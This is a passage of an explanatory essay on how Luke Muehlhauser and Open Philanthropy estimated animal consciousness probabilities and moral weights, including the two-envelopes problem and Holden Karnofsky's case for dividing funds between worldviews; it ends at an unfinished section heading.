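# Luke Muehlhauser and Open Philanthropy on moral weight: comparing help for animals with help for people

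## Why a funder needs moral weights, and the 2017 report on which beings are conscious

Moral weight measures how much the welfare of one kind of animal counts compared with the welfare of a person. Any funder whose money could go to either has to take some view of it, if only by habit. In *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, Muehlhauser (2017) asked how a funder should compare its options if it could expect a fixed amount of money to dramatically improve the welfare of 10,000 rainbow trout, 1,000 pigs, or 100 adult humans.

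The answer depends partly on whether trout and pigs are *moral patients*, the philosophers' term for beings that matter for their own sake. Nobody can yet settle which animals qualify, so a funder works with a *probability of moral patienthood*. A moral patient can still count for little, so the funder also needs a *moral weight*, which is how much a given stretch of a species' experience counts relative to a comparable stretch of human experience, with humans set at 1. Suppose, for simplicity, that the help does each trout, pig and person a comparable amount of good. Then helping the 100 people is better than helping the pigs only if a pig's moral weight is below 0.1, and better than helping the trout only if a trout's is below 0.01. The weights in this comparison are *expected moral weights*, averaged over everything the funder is unsure of, with zero for the case in which the animal is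 not a moral patient.

Luke Muehlhauser wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker that funds both farm animal welfare and global health, and that renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz; Coefficient Giving (2025) reports over $4 billion given in partnership with the couple. The usual benchmark for helping people is GiveWell, a charity evaluator that recommends global health programmes such as malaria nets and vaccination. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, puts the funding committed to GiveWell's recommendations at $4.5 billion from 2026 through 2028.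 Holden Karnofsky, who founded GiveWell with Elie Hassenfeld according to the encyclopedia article *Coefficient Giving*, commented on drafts of the report and devised Open Philanthropy's scheme for dividing money between moral outlooks. Muehlhauser joined in 2015 and worked as a research analyst on subjects from forecasting to animal consciousness, according to his Coefficient Giving staff profile, *Luke Muehlhauser*. He warns in the report that he is not an expert in any of the fields he surveys.

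### One criterion, four assumptions

The report is roughly 140,000 words long. Muehlhauser said in a public question session on the Effective Altruism Forum on 28 June 2017 that it took more than 800 hours. It covers only part of the patienthood question. Philosophers have proposed many tests for who counts morally, including rational agency, self-awareness, the capacity for pleasure and pain, and membership of the human species. Muehlhauser examined one, phenomenal consciousness, which a creature has if there is something it is like to be that creature. He picked it because it seemed to him the most widely endorsed test, and because it was the one he felt surest of.

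Muehlhauser defines consciousness by example, because a stricter definition would take sides between theories. When he played basketball as a teenager, he would sometimes twist an ankle and feel nothing until the play ended. The pain he then felt is an example of conscious experience, while his nervous system's earlier response to the injury is, as far as he knows, an example of unconscious processing. He says little about pleasure and pain specifically, so his probability that a chicken is conscious is not a probability that it can suffer. He does suspect that he might not care about a creature whose experience included neither pleasure nor pain.

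Muehlhauser also assumes four contested positions. The first is *physicalism*, the view that physical processes will turn out to explain consciousness completely. The second is *functionalism*, the view that a system is conscious because of the information processing it carries out, whatever it is made of, much as both brains and computers can have memory. The third is *illusionism*, the view that consciousness is real but some of its seemingly central features are illusions. For example, people's vision seems to have no gap, although each eye has a blind spot, and the scientist's job is to explain why it seems that way. Muehlhauser thinks the same is true of the feeling that experience has some inner quality that no mechanical account could capture. The fourth is *fuzziness*, the view that "conscious", like "alive", has no sharp boundary, either between creatures or within one.

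Muehlhauser held all four views before he started and came out more convinced of them, which he concedes could be confirmation bias. He thinks they affect the results less than one might expect. Physicalism and functionalism mostly make it harder to conclude that everything is conscious, and he is not sure illusionism implies much about which animals are conscious. Fuzziness causes more trouble, because if consciousness has no sharp boundary, it is hard to say what a 60% chance that an animal is conscious means. He admits that assuming fuzziness makes the question difficult even to formulate.

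These rest on Muehlhauser's view that his moral judgments are predictions of what he would value if he knew more and had longer to think, rather than descriptions of objective moral facts. Philosophers call this approach ideal advisor theory. On this view, a trout is a moral patient if it has properties that a better-informed Muehlhauser would care about. If the trout is not conscious, he is unsure whether he cares about it getting what it wants any more than he cares about a chess program winning.

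### The search for a dividing line

Muehlhauser initially had some hope of finding a place on the evolutionary tree where the probability of consciousness drops sharply. A good theory of consciousness would identify one, but he read several and found none that predicted with any precision what people report about their own experience. His example is the philosopher Michael Tye's theory, under which a conscious state must be ready to affect beliefs and desires. People with blindsight, a result of brain damage, deny seeing anything in part of their visual field yet guess correctly what is there. Tye explains this by saying that these guesses are not beliefs. That explanation requires an account of belief that excludes blindsighted guesses but includes some other weakly held hunches, and Muehlhauser could not find one spelled out.

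Next he tried arguing by analogy. He made a table of some forty features that might indicate consciousness, from pain receptors to tool use, and checked which animals have them, but he didn't have time to fill in most of it. A bigger problem was that many of these features also appear where nobody expects consciousness. People do fairly complicated things while sleepwalking. A slime mould, which has no neurons, can store memories and solve mazes. By the estimate he uses, the human gut has around 400 million neurons, more than a chicken's whole brain.

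The most promising dividing line between conscious and non-conscious beings was the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. Many doctors and scientists have long regarded it as the seat of human consciousness, and severe disruption of it does seem to abolish experience. Neither chickens nor trout have the mammalian version, the neocortex. But Muehlhauser cites children born with almost no cerebral hemispheres, who smile, laugh and prefer particular toys and tunes. In a survey of 108 of their main caregivers, 94% thought the child could feel pain. This evidence is suggestive at best, since such children cannot describe any experience and usually keep small pieces of cortex, which may take on unusual functions. His more general point, that birds and fish might be conscious through some other structure even if humans need a cortex, seems stronger. He concluded that the case for a cortex requirement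 was unconvincing, and he found no other dividing line to replace it.

The remaining considerations were broad and conflicting. Muehlhauser thinks it plausible that any intelligent behaviour could in principle occur without consciousness, so an animal's cleverness is weaker evidence of consciousness than it seems. People also readily see minds in things, even in moving geometric shapes. Both are reasons to be slower to call an animal conscious. On the other side, researchers keep finding sophisticated behaviour in more species, such as fish that work out their social rank by inference, and even the field's sceptics accept the trend. Consciousness might also be much simpler than he supposes, in which case it is probably common. Given these considerations, he could not justify a probability of consciousness above 95% for any non-human species, including chimpanzees, or below 5% for any animal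 with at least a couple of orders of magnitude more neurons than the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302.

### The guesses and the factors behind them

Between those limits he guessed. Only afterwards did he ask himself what had been driving the guesses, and he came up with four factors:

- **Evolutionary distance from humans.** Humans are the one species he can be sure about, so a close relative is a better bet than a distant one.
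- **Similarity of brain.** The reasoning is the same, applied to the organ that does the work.
- **Sophistication of behaviour.** He knows of no case of unconscious long-term logical planning in people, and an animal with rich behaviour meets the requirements of more of the competing theories.
- **Number of neurons.** A brain with more processing power runs a greater variety of computations, some of which might be conscious, and is likelier to pass a threshold if there is one.

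He calls each of these very weak evidence, and he had no formula for combining them. After writing them down, he kept thinking about how much such evidence should count, and his numbers "shifted around a bit". The table gives his quick ratings on each factor and his two probabilities, which apply to normally functioning adults.

| | Last shared ancestor with humans (million years ago) | Similarity of brain | Sophistication of behaviour | Neurons | Probability of consciousness, defined by example | Probability of "consciousness of a sort I intuitively morally care about" |
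|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | n/a | n/a | Very high | 86 billion | >99% | >99% |
| Chimpanzees | 6.7 | High | High | about 28 billion | 85% | 90% |
| Cows | 96.5 | Moderate/high | Low | about 10 billion | 75% | 80% |
| Chickens | 311.9 | Low/moderate | Low | about 221 million | 70% | 80% |
| Rainbow trout | 453.3 | Low | Low | about 12 million | 60% | 70% |
| Common fruit flies | 796.6 | Very low | Very low | 120,000 | 10% | 25% |
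| Gazami crabs | 796.6 | Very low | Very low | about 100,000 | 7% | 20% |
| AlphaGo | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a | <5% | <5% |

AlphaGo here means the version of DeepMind's Go-playing program that played Lee Sedol in 2016. Muehlhauser could largely trace what the program does and saw nothing in it that looked like consciousness. He still gave a small probability that it was conscious, because many scholars hold theories that would seem to imply it was.

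The second column is higher because Muehlhauser expects the category of experience he would care about to be slightly broader than the one people pick out with human examples. In the question session, he gave the example of fairly elaborate processes that may occur in a brain without reaching the part of the mind that reports on itself, perhaps something like two systems in conflict over a painful signal. He would bet against ending up caring about these, but not with great confidence. The broader category makes the most difference at the bottom of the table, where it more than doubles the figure for fruit flies and nearly triples the one for crabs.

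Muehlhauser expected laypeople to find his probability that chimpanzees are conscious surprisingly low and his probability for crabs surprisingly high. Both result from his being so unsure about all attributions of consciousness that his estimates all move towards 50%. He guessed that most experts on animal consciousness would find his probabilities too low for every animal except the fly and the crab. He attributed this difference partly to his own distrust of published studies and partly to the fact that people who doubt that animals are conscious are unlikely to spend a career on the subject.

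### What the numbers can bear

In his announcement of the report, *New Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, Muehlhauser (2017) calls the probabilities "made-up" and difficult to justify. He has evidence that he is well calibrated on trivia questions, meaning that about 70% of the things he calls 70% likely turn out to be true, but he has none for judgments about consciousness and knows of nobody who does. He also says that the report surveys the evidence and then states his intuitions after reading it, without arguing for these values over others. He is "genuinely unsure" whether anyone should act on such figures. He defends publishing them because people already act as if they held some such probabilities, treating rocks differently from fish and fish differently from humans, and because others can dispute a stated number more easily than an unstated one.

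In the hardest challenge of the question session, a participant asked why Open Philanthropy should base its recommendations on one employee's preferences about which animals matter instead of inquiring into moral status directly. Muehlhauser answered that the report was a direct inquiry, but from an anti-realist starting point: if the universe contains no objective values, there is only what particular creatures value and would value on reflection. The participant replied that anti-realism is no more widely accepted than realism, that it has many versions, and that colleagues had no reason to consult Muehlhauser's idealised preferences unless they too accepted ideal advisor theory and took him as a stand-in for themselves.

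In his long reply, he conceded that he could not prove the theory, and that even he would not be fully convinced if he spent a year writing up the best case for it. But he argued that a funder that waits for moral philosophy to be settled will never give anything away, and that one that ignores these questions answers them anyway without examining them. He said ideal advisor theory was especially popular among the staff who had thought hardest about the organisation's philosophy of giving. The people deciding on farm animal grants disagreed substantially with his moral intuitions and did not rely on them alone. Readers with other views could use the empirical sections to draw their own conclusions. The participant replied again that he was treating a major debate as solved, and that so many colleagues settling on the same niche theory looked more like copying than independent judgment.

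The objection applies more strongly to the second column than to the first. The first concerns whether a trout has experience, so a moral realist can use it and discount it because the evidence is thin. The second is by definition about what Muehlhauser would care about, and someone with different values has no obvious way to convert it. Another questioner challenged the first column too, arguing that if "conscious" has no objective boundary, then giving a fruit fly a 10% chance of being conscious is partly a judgment about where to draw one. Muehlhauser more or less agreed, but said it is cumbersome to write any other way. He pointed out that people talk about the likelihood of finding a mountain somewhere without thinking that "mountain" has an objective definition.

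### Fish

The investigation had already led to one grantmaking decision months before publication. Open Philanthropy had been undecided about fish. Muehlhauser looked for a good place to draw a line between chickens and fish and could not find one, so he saw little justification for claiming to know that their chances of being conscious differed greatly. Humans harm and kill far more fish than chickens, and some ways of helping fish looked cheap, so the organisation began to investigate fish welfare grants.

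Open Philanthropy had recommended more than $1 million in fish welfare grants by the day of the question session. It recorded an early grant of $317,060 to the Albert Schweitzer Foundation for a fish welfare standard for German retailers. In June 2017 it granted $2,528,678 for research on farmed fish, crabs, octopuses and their relatives. One reason, according to the grant page, *Humane Slaughter Association*, was that fish make up about three quarters of all farmed vertebrates alive at any time, yet Open Philanthropy knew of no major animal welfare group with a campaign focused on them. The funding has continued, and in February 2026 Coefficient Giving (2026) announced about $7 million for technology to reduce the suffering of fish at capture and slaughter.

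Muehlhauser attached a warning to the decision. A low enough moral weight for fish, he wrote, could undo the case for fish grants, even if the case for chickens held up. In his opening choice, if trout certainly matter, 10,000 trout count as much as 100 people when each trout has one hundredth of a person's moral weight. If a trout has only a 70% chance of mattering, that weight rises to one seventieth. This is a small change, whereas he thought the weights of whichever animals are conscious could differ by several orders of magnitude. In 2017 he had barely begun to think about those weights.

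## The 2018 notes: a definition of moral weight and ranges for seven species

In *Preliminary thoughts on moral weight*, Muehlhauser (2018) made a first attempt at estimating those weights. He adapted the post from internal notes he had written for Open Philanthropy and published it on the discussion site LessWrong on 14 August 2018. He warned at the start that he had written it quickly, that it was at a "brainstorming" stage, and that it did not express his own endorsed views or those of his employer. He thought philosophers had said very little about the subject, and he hoped others would build on his approach or show that it was misguided.

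### What the weights compare

*Preliminary thoughts on moral weight* uses a simplified classical utilitarianism, in which only a being's moment-to-moment conscious experience matters. Violating an animal's rights or frustrating its preferences counts only to the extent that it changes how the animal feels. Muehlhauser also considers only typical members of a species having standard good and bad experiences, such as eating suitable food or suffering damage to a sensitive patch of skin. A trout's moral weight is then something like the moral importance of 10 seconds of a typical trout's experience of some injury, compared with that of 10 seconds of a typical human's experience of the same injury.

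This weight takes for granted that the trout is a moral patient, so to get the expected moral weight one would "naively" multiply it by the probability of moral patienthood. The benefit of a project would then be:

*expected moral weight × number of individuals × average minutes of conscious experience affected × average size of the improvement during those minutes*

Muehlhauser says "naively" because he thinks the formula fails, due to the two-envelopes problem described below. In a reply to a reader, he also worried about counting the same evidence twice. Many features of a species are evidence both about whether it is conscious and about how much its experience matters if it is, so someone who lowers both estimates for trout because of their small brains may be making this mistake.

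### Speed, unity and intensity

One reason 10 seconds of one animal's experience might matter more than 10 seconds of another's is a difference in the "clock speed" of consciousness. A hummingbird reacts to some things much faster than a person can, and if any of those reactions are under conscious control, it probably has more subjective moments in each minute. Small animals in general probably have faster clock speeds, because short limbs swing back and forth more quickly than long ones and there is little benefit in reacting much faster than the body can move. Muehlhauser's impression is that most people value experience by how long it feels, so if a hummingbird's clock speed is three times his, a minute of its pleasure is worth three minutes of his, other things being equal.

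Another candidate is how unified the experience is. Muehlhauser borrows three kinds of unity from the philosopher Tim Bayne:

- **Subject unity:** the experiences all belong to the same subject.
- **Representational unity:** their contents fit together, as when someone hears music as coming from behind a bartender they can see.
- **Phenomenal unity:** there is something it is like to hear the music and see the bartender together, over and above having each experience.

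He suspects many people would not care much about representational unity. People with visual agnosia have trouble combining what they see into objects, and it would be odd to conclude that their sensory experiences matter less. But the philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks animal consciousness is radically less unified than human consciousness, and cites this as a major reason not to give most animals much moral weight.

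Another factor on Muehlhauser's list is the intensity of pleasure and pain. He guesses that he would endure about 10 seconds of the worst pain he has ever felt to avoid about two months of the mildest feeling he would call discomfort. Two months is roughly 500,000 times as long as 10 seconds, so if badness simply adds up over time, his worst pain was about 500,000 times as intense as his mildest discomfort. He doubts that his worst pain is anywhere near the worst possible. Intensity may not be separate from unity, but if it is, it could affect the weights more than anything else on his list.

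### The seven ranges

He then gives "plausible ranges" for someone with a particular set of intuitions. These are 80% prediction intervals, with a 10% chance that the true value is below the range and a 10% chance that it is above. Each range applies only if the species is a moral patient. The last two columns below are simple arithmetic on his numbers.

| | Low end | High end | High end divided by low end | Midpoint on a logarithmic scale |
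|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chimpanzees | 0.001 | 2 | 2,000 | 0.045 |
| Pigs | 0.0005 | 3.5 | 7,000 | 0.042 |
| Cows | 0.0001 | 5 | 50,000 | 0.022 |
| Chickens | 0.00005 | 10 | 200,000 | 0.022 |
| Rainbow trout | 0.00001 | 13 | 1,300,000 | 0.011 |
| Fruit flies | 0.000001 | 20 | 20,000,000 | 0.0045 |

The ranges widen in both directions as the animals get smaller and simpler. They reflect Muehlhauser's intuitions that self-awareness and the ability to reflect on one's life as a whole matter little, and that clock speed and the intensity of experience matter a great deal. The low ends come from the possibility that experience is much less intense in simpler, less flexible brains. The high ends come partly from faster clock speeds and partly from the possibility that simple animals feel things more intensely, perhaps because they have no linguistic thoughts to distract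 them.

Disunity also raises the high ends of the ranges, although Dennett's view suggests the opposite. Muehlhauser compares a loosely unified animal to a split-brain patient, supposing that the surgery leaves two streams of consciousness. One might value that patient's experience at about twice the usual amount, and the animal's weight might get a similar increase. So two people could agree on how unified a chicken's mind is, yet one could raise its moral weight for that reason and the other lower it.

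Muehlhauser wrote that it would not surprise him to learn that his values, fully thought through, gave pigs more weight than humans, or only 0.0001 times as much. His probabilities of moral patienthood for any animal at least as complex as a crab ran only from 0.2 to 1, so the weights are a much bigger source of uncertainty. Near the start of the notes, he poses a choice between helping 10,000 trout and helping 100 people. Under his range for trout, the 10,000 trout could count for as little as a tenth of one person or as much as 130,000 people, if they count at all. The break-even weight of 0.01 is almost exactly in the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, so the range gives a funder practically no help with the decision.

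### The two-envelopes problem

Muehlhauser warned twice against averaging over a wide range, though this is the natural response. He cited the two-envelopes problem, named after a puzzle about money. In that puzzle, one of two envelopes contains twice as much as the other. Whichever envelope a person picks, the other seems equally likely to hold half as much or double. That averages out at 1.25 times as much, so the person should swap. By the same reasoning, the person should then swap back.

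Suppose a chicken is equally likely to be worth 0.01 humans or 1 human. If the human is the unit, the chicken is worth (0.01 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.505 humans on average. If the chicken is the unit, a human is worth either 100 chickens or 1, which averages 50.5. That makes a chicken worth 1 ÷ 50.5, or about 0.02 humans. Both calculations use the same probabilities and correct arithmetic, but a funder choosing between ten chickens and one person would help the chickens under the first and the person under the second.

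Muehlhauser's real range for chickens, 0.00005 to 10, makes the gap far larger. Calculating an average from it requires a guess about how the probability is spread between the two ends and beyond them, and such guesses come from his readers, not from him. A log-uniform fit makes every tenfold step within the distribution's limits equally likely. Its mean is about 3, so a chicken counts for about three people. A lognormal fit, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, has a mean of about 1,900. Most of the log-uniform mean and nearly all of the lognormal mean come from weights above 10, and the range gives only their total probability, which is 10%.

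Fitting a different curve to the range would not help much, because the two ends alone produce the contradiction. With the human as the unit, a 10% chance that a chicken is worth more than 10 humans adds at least 1 to the average, so the mean value of a chicken is at least 1 human. With the chicken as the unit, a 10% chance that a human is worth more than 20,000 chickens adds at least 2,000 to the average, which implies that a chicken is worth at most 0.0005 humans. The midpoint avoids the contradiction, since 0.022 humans per chicken is the same as about 45 chickens per human. But it leaves out how much is at stake at the extremes, which a funder who cares about expected value can't ignore.

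### What happened when a reader multiplied

In *Moral weights for various species and distributions* (2022), Vasco Grilo fitted several kinds of distribution to the ranges and multiplied the results by the 2017 probabilities of moral patienthood. He assumed 80% for pigs, which the 2017 table left out. Under the log-uniform fit, which he preferred, expected moral weights ran from 0.49 for chimpanzees to 3.0 for trout, with chickens at 2.41 and fruit flies at 1.95. He concluded that animals and humans have similar moral value. He rejected the lognormal fit, under which one fruit fly outweighs 2.46 million people. He argued that weights that large would seem to require frequent, extremely intense experiences, which evolution probably would not favour because they are so distracting.

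Later that month he used the chicken figure in a second post, *Corporate campaigns for chicken welfare…* He compared these campaigns, which press companies to improve conditions for the chickens in their supply chains, with GiveWell's Maximum Impact Fund, which paid for the human health programmes GiveWell thought best. Grilo multiplied the chicken-years improved per dollar by the size of the improvement and by the expected moral weight, much as in the naive formula. The campaigns came out about 11,600 times as cost-effective using means and 39 times using medians. Grilo cautioned that the estimate leaves out some effects and that such a large real difference would be unusual. He still thought the campaigns were better, because the mean weight would have to drop to about 0.0002 for the two to be equally cost-effective. However, the same log-uniform fit gives a chicken a weight of about 0.00017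 when the chicken is the unit, so changing the unit would by itself remove the campaigns' advantage.

In a reply under the earlier post, Muehlhauser called the numbers "extremely made up" and said that producing more reasonable ones "would not be that hard", at least for moral weights. He said he had spent more time on the probabilities of consciousness, but that those would probably be different by then too.

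Other commenters objected to the method or to the high ends of the ranges. Derek Shiller suspected that the ranges reflected several incompatible theories, which no smooth curve could represent properly. Morgan Rivers thought the chance of any animal outweighing a human was too small to consider, and would have capped every distribution at 1. Grilo generally answered such objections by arguing that a mean weight as low as 0.01 requires the chance of a chicken outweighing a human to be below 1%, which he found hard to defend given how little anyone understands consciousness. That is a fair argument against overconfidence, but it too depends on using the human as the unit.

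### Is there a right unit?

Muehlhauser links to an essay by Brian Tomasik, who thinks the problem is fatal unless one adds further assumptions, at least where the uncertainty is moral. If a funder has decided what it values, such as a certain kind of activity in the brain's pleasure centres, but doesn't know how much of it chickens have, it can take an average. The funder is then uncertain about a real quantity, like the amount of cash in the envelopes.

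Comparisons become harder when the funder is unsure what to value, because the average of several moral views depends on how each one is written. Suppose that on one view a chicken counts as much as a human, and on another it counts a hundredth as much. The second view can be written as 1 for a human and 0.01 for a chicken, or as 100 for a human and 1 for a chicken, and the choices it implies are the same either way. Averaged with the equal view, the first notation makes a human worth about 2 chickens (1 against 0.505), and the second makes a human worth about 50 (50.5 against 1). Tomasik doesn't think any fact makes one notation correct. He prefers to imagine a parliament in which each view has a faction and the factions bargain over the resources.

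Michael St. Jules, who shared Tomasik's scepticism until about December 2023, replies in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* (2024) that human welfare is the right unit. St. Jules argues that people know what suffering is from their own case, and that how bad it seems to them does not depend on any theory of it. Learning that the human brain has 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion would not make a headache matter less. People don't know how much of the same thing goes on in a chicken, which is a question of fact. St. Jules points out that Muehlhauser reasoned this way in 2017, when he started from the pain of a sprained ankle and hoped that nothing like it happened to fish. The chicken also makes a poor unit because it might have no moral weight, in which case a human would be worth infinitely many chickens.

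The obvious objection is that intelligent aliens could reason the same way from their own suffering. Humans and aliens might then agree on every probability, yet each conclude that the other mattered more. St. Jules accepts this, arguing that each side has direct access only to its own experience. St. Jules also concedes that the same problem can arise within one person's life, for instance when someone is unsure how to weigh unpleasant feelings against considered preferences. In such cases, St. Jules would use something like Tomasik's parliament.

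How much this helps with the 2018 ranges depends on what Muehlhauser was unsure about. The speed of a hummingbird's experience seems to be a factual question, and St. Jules's argument fits it well. Whether a divided mind should count double is a question about values, which choosing a unit does not answer. The ranges include both kinds of uncertainty. If one accepts both the human unit and the ranges, the average for chickens is at least 1, because of the upper end of their range, which Muehlhauser says he made up.

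### One quantity or several?

All of this assumes that "moral weight" refers to a single thing. In 2020 Jason Schukraft, writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, separated two ideas that people often conflate. *Capacity for welfare* is how good or bad an animal's life can go. *Moral status* is how much a given amount of welfare counts, depending on whose it is. The philosopher Peter Singer thinks equal pains count equally whoever feels them, but he can still hold that a person dying of cancer is likely to suffer more than a mouse. Shelly Kagan, another philosopher, thinks the same amount of welfare is worth more in a being of higher status.

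Schukraft at first thought Muehlhauser was talking almost entirely about capacity for welfare. He later found that the 2018 notes switched quickly between capacity, status and something like the welfare a typical animal actually experiences, which he called "a bit confusing". The definition seems closest to the last of these. Ten seconds of a particular injury might cause a small fraction of the most pain a human can feel and a large fraction of the most a trout can feel, so knowing each animal's limits would not be enough to compare the two experiences. The difference also matters for the naive formula, because if the "size of the improvement" is already on a scale common to all species, multiplying by a weight for intensity counts intensity twice.

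Even capacity for welfare may be harder to estimate than it looks. *The acuity problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from August 2026, distinguishes an animal's acuity, the number of levels of pain it can tell apart, from how bad its worst pain is. The post gives the hypothetical example of a man called Loïc, who can feel slight discomfort and unbearable agony but nothing in between. His acuity is very low, but his worst pain is as bad as a normal person's.

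The post's author argues that when an animal faces more complicated choices, this is evidence only that it has more levels of feeling, though researchers often expect its feelings to be more intense. Suppose an ant feels mild hunger and the fear of drowning equally strongly, so it risks its life for a leaf floating in a puddle. Evolution could fix this by adding a worse feeling at the top of the scale or an intermediate one. Either change lets the ant make finer distinctions, but only the first increases how much it can suffer.

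One reply is that needlessly severe pain would distract a simple animal from its other needs, so natural selection should keep its worst pains mild. The author answers that an animal close to death may well benefit from pain so strong that it can attend to nothing else. Neither side offers measurements, and the examples are invented, so the post does not show that ants or chickens suffer intensely. But it weakens one common reason for thinking they don't, and the low ends of Muehlhauser's ranges depend on the possibility that the intensity of suffering falls sharply as brains get simpler.

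## Karnofsky's case for dividing the money instead of settling on one weight

Muehlhauser's ranges are too wide for a funder to settle on a single number. Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, had already argued that it did not have to use one. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), he described a policy of allocating significant money to each *worldview* that the organisation found highly plausible. A worldview, in his sense, is a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. These include beliefs about facts, morality and how to handle uncertainty, which he thought were often very hard to disentangle.

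### Hens and malaria nets

Karnofsky's clearest example compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, with campaigns that press companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. GiveWell estimated that the foundation could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that the campaigns spared over 200 hens from cages per dollar, a figure it later lowered. Karnofsky roughly assumed that each hen's life was 25% better for two years, and counted this as half a year of hen life. At that rate, a dollar buys 100 hen-years, so each costs one cent.

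If a hen's year matters as much as a person's, the campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as helping people. If a person's year matters 100 times as much, the campaigns still do about 100 times as much good. The two are equal only if a hen has about 1/10,000 of a person's moral weight. If hens don't suffer in a way that matters, the campaigns do no good.

Karnofsky thought a near-tie was unlikely, because the true weight would have to lie in a narrow range around 1/10,000. Muehlhauser's later range for chickens supports this. Under the log-uniform fit described earlier, and assuming chickens are moral patients, the two causes have only about a 9% chance of being within a factor of two of each other. Helping hens usually comes out ahead, because the break-even weight is only twice the low end of Muehlhauser's range. Karnofsky added that the real gap is probably smaller than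 10,000 to 1, because both estimates are imprecise and extreme results tend to shrink on closer inspection, but he set this aside.

### Why not back the best guess?

Karnofsky takes seriously the argument that if one cause is probably far better than the other, a funder should work out which one and give it everything. Investors diversify because losing all their money would be a disaster, but a funder faces no comparable penalty for accomplishing nothing. Open Philanthropy therefore aims to be risk-neutral, accepting a high chance of failure if the possible benefit is large enough. And if being correct would make a worldview 10,000 times better than the others, even a 1% chance that it is correct seems enough to justify giving it all the money.

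Karnofsky's case for spreading the money rests on two conditions, the first of which is deep uncertainty. He could imagine coming to see any of several worldviews as the best just by thinking more carefully about information he already had, partly because some intelligent people know the arguments for each worldview and still reject it. He also doubted the practice of calculating expected value from poorly grounded numbers. Overall, he tended to think of the plausible worldviews as "in the same ballpark" of expected value.

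The other condition is diminishing returns. Karnofsky thought tens of millions of dollars a year could fund the best opportunities in an area like farm animal welfare, and that ten times as much money would accomplish only about twice as much. (He made an exception for cash transfers to the global poor, which can absorb far more.)

A footnote to *Worldview diversification* describes a funder with ten worldviews. Suppose a grant does 1 unit of good under each of nine worldviews and 5 units under the tenth. Making one grant to each does 14 units of good, while putting all the money behind the best worldview only doubles its 5 units to 10. In a second version, the funder's estimates contain mistakes, and a grant really does 1,000 units of good under one worldview and none under another, but the funder doesn't know which. Spreading the money then does at least 1,008 units of good, because some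 of it is certain to go to the 1,000-unit worldview, while concentrating it does about 208 on average.

The first result holds only if the gap between worldviews is fairly small. If the best worldview is *k* times as good as each of the others, spreading the money produces *k* + 9 units and concentrating it produces 2*k*, so concentrating is better once *k* is above 9. Karnofsky acknowledges that the argument holds only for worldviews with reasonably similar expected value, and that a lead of orders of magnitude likely outweighs diminishing returns.

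By Karnofsky's own figures, if a hen has 1% of a human's moral weight, a dollar spent on the hen campaigns does 100 times as much good as a dollar spent on malaria nets. If returns kept diminishing at the rate he suggests, each tenfold increase in spending would cut the value of the last dollar to a fifth, and the campaigns would need about 700 times their original budget before that lead disappeared. So the expected-value argument supports funding nets as well only if one distrusts the comparison that put the hens so far ahead. Karnofsky does distrust it, but then his case for funding both depends mostly on that distrust.

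Karnofsky also offers an argument that avoids comparing worldviews on one scale. He imagines that they belong to different people who will never agree. Some care about animals as deeply as they care about humans, and others don't care about animals at all. They negotiate behind a "veil of ignorance", before any of them knows who will be rich. Karnofsky thinks they might agree that anyone who ends up with vastly more money than the rest should put some into each person's most important causes, up to the point of diminishing returns. By his numbers, the rich person gives up only about half of what they could have achieved for their own cause, and everyone else is far better off.

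This deal is appealing, but it represents only people's views about chickens. Karnofsky says in a footnote that one could in theory extend the exercise to the value systems of animals. Giving a vote to each of the billions of caged hens would presumably change the terms a great deal.

His other reasons are practical. Staff who know several causes can expand one of them quickly if the organisation changes its mind. Donors with different convictions can use its research, and outsiders can judge its motives more easily when some of its causes are familiar. A funder making several long-shot bets is also more likely to see at least one succeed, which helps it learn whether its judgment is good. Most of these benefits apply to large institutions. Karnofsky didn't think diversification made sense for an individual giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, or for anyone highly confident that one cause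 is far better than the rest.

Karnofsky had not worked out how much money each worldview should get. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had enough for every grant that met its standards, so it could put off the question.

### Two views, two buckets

By January 2018 Open Philanthropy expected to give away much more, and Karnofsky published an update on how to divide the money. He reduced the many possible disagreements over moral weight to two positions. On the *animal-inclusive view*, one estimates moral weights explicitly despite great uncertainty, and gives at least 1% of a human's weight to most of the birds, fish and mammals that a funder has good opportunities to help cheaply. On the *human-centric view*, non-human animals in effect have zero weight. Each view would get its own bucket of capital, with its own standard for judging grants. Work on the long-term future would have separate buckets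 and probably at least half the money, so the choice between animals and people mainly concerns *near-termist giving*, which aims at effects over the next several decades.

Karnofsky called the two-way split a crude simplification but believed most people fall into one camp or the other. The split leaves out every weight between zero and 1%, including the 2016 break-even weight of 0.01%. If a chicken is a moral patient, the log-uniform fit to Muehlhauser's range gives about a 45% chance that its weight falls in that gap.

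Someone might hold the human-centric view that Karnofsky takes seriously because they distrust explicit estimates of moral weight that come largely from ignorance, and so stay with conventional opinion. Or they might think that people have special obligations to other people. Karnofsky does not accept the belief that chickens feel nothing as a basis for the view. He had become convinced that no existing evidence could justify high confidence that animals lack morally relevant consciousness. He thought a funder should handle that doubt by ordinary averaging, using probabilities like those in Muehlhauser's 2017 table. The buckets are therefore meant for disagreements about morality and method.

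Karnofsky calls the alternative to buckets the "default approach", which averages over everything. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a chicken should count 1% as much as a human and a 50% chance that it should count for nothing. Its expected moral weight is 0.5%. Helping 300,000 chickens is then like helping 1,500 people, so it is better than helping 1,000 people, but helping 100,000 chickens is like helping only 500 and is worse. At the 2016 prices, this weight is 50 times the break-even weight, so helping hens would be much the better use of the money.

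### Four objections to averaging

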